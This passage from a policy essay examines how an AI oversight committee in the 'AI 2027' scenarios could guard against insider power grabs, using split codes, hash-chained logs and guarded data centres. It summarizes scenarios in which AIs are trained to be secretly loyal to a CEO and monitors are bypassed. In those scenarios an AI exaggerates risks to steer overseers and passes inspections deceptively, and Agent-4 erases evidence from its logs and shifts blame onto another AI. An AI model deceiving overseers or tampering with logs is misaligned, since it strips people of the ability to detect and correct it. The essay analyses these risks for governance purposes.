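Neither safeguard prevents two officers from conspiring, or stops anyone who already has the code. Both also mostly restrain subordinates. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the officers who receive the order check that it is genuine without judging whether it is wise. The committee in *AI 2027* instead needs to restrain the people at the top.

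The committee's members could adapt the technique. Cryptographers can split a code into fifteen pieces so that any eight, but no fewer, can reconstruct it. Each member would hold one piece. The machines running the AI would reject any order without the code, whatever the AI had learned in training. This would improve on the rules in the Spec because, as Kokotajlo and colleagues stress, a company can train an AI to follow such a document but can't check whether the training worked.

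A code doesn't show whether its holder approved an order freely. An attacker could demand pieces of the code as Chun's generals demanded President Choi's signature, though he would have to find eight people instead of one.

Locks also annoy people who want to act quickly. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer cited above on Perimeter, claimed that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied it. The committee would face similar pressure. In the story, the Vice President already argues that Congress would be too slow to control the AI.

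### Who controls the log and the machines

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, describes a version of the story in which the logs fail before the committee exists. In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to push him aside, as it withdrew the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance once it no longer needed him. He plots with a private AI that keeps no record of their conversations. In August he persuades a few submissive employees to give him the access he lacks, supposedly to investigate spies. He uses it to get the monitors out of the way, and copies of his AI then train OpenBrain's models to be secretly loyal to him.

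The President creates the Oversight Committee soon afterwards. Its members make decisions by vote. Some consider a power grab of their own, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. When rival executives demand an inspection, the AI passes every test. The committee looks stable because one member has already moved against the others without their knowledge.

The chief executive acts because he believes his opportunity is closing, and he puts off deciding what to do with the loyal AIs. His motive is preventive, and he hurries because a committee meant to protect everyone is about to be set up. Announcing shared control six months in advance gives the current controller six months to get around it. It would be safer to secure the logs and permissions before announcing the committee.

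Kastner suggests that tamper-proof oversight should cover every employee, that all powerful AIs inside the company should follow the Spec, and that no single person or AI should understand the whole security system. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends special internal audits, a monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and plans for responding to internal power grabs.

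A committee could make its log harder to alter by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one. Anyone who changed an old entry would then have to change every later fingerprint, and members who had kept copies would notice. But this doesn't help if somebody prevents an entry from being written, as Kastner's chief executive did.

The data centres that run the AI also need guards. If the President's soldiers surround the buildings, he can lock out the other members even if every approval system works. The committee could divide the AI among sites with different guards, but then the members might start to resemble rulers with separate forces.

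### Later scenarios with several AIs

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts with three American companies only a month apart. Two of them, Elaris and NeuroMorph, merge. The President then orders the leading AIs, OpenBrain's Agent-4 and Elaris's Elara-3, to test each other for hidden goals. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3. The human experts can't tell which AI to believe, although the President eventually shuts Agent-4 down.

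Members of a ruling group who each had their own AI adviser could face the same difficulty. If one adviser accused a colleague of plotting and the colleague's adviser accused the first adviser in return, a frightened ruler might become much more alarmed without being any better informed.

That scenario also has an Oversight Committee, and the United States offers its closest allies seats on it. They can vote on decisions that might give America a decisive military advantage, but not on most daily business. These allied members would make a secret majority harder to assemble if a plotter needed their votes.

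In July 2026 the same group went further and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's plan would also demand more openness from AI companies and spread power among more companies and countries. The group's members had already called the concentration of power in the *AI 2027* committee "less-than-desirable".

### Criticisms of the scenarios

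Perry World House's complaint about speculation, mentioned earlier, criticized *AI 2027*. Marcus argues in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that such stories are practically marketing for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, because they make powerful AI seem imminent, which helps the companies raise money.

Later dates would do little to weaken the argument about the committee. The AI Futures Project says that 2027 was its single most likely year, not its median forecast, and that many of the same dynamics would appear in 2030 or 2035. The uncertainty about what happens after 2026 is a more serious problem for the argument. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the story through 2026 largely on existing trends, but they admit that later events, including the whole history of the enlarged committee, are much harder to predict.

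The AI Futures Project team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. A LessWrong commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation by a loyal AI could raise the odds of such a dictatorship more than tenfold. A tenfold rise in the odds would raise a 0.1% chance to about 1%, and a 2% chance to about 17%.

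That objection concerns a slow takeover through speeches, social media and advice to politicians. It applies less to a committee member whose AI already commands the robots, because he would not need to persuade the public before acting.
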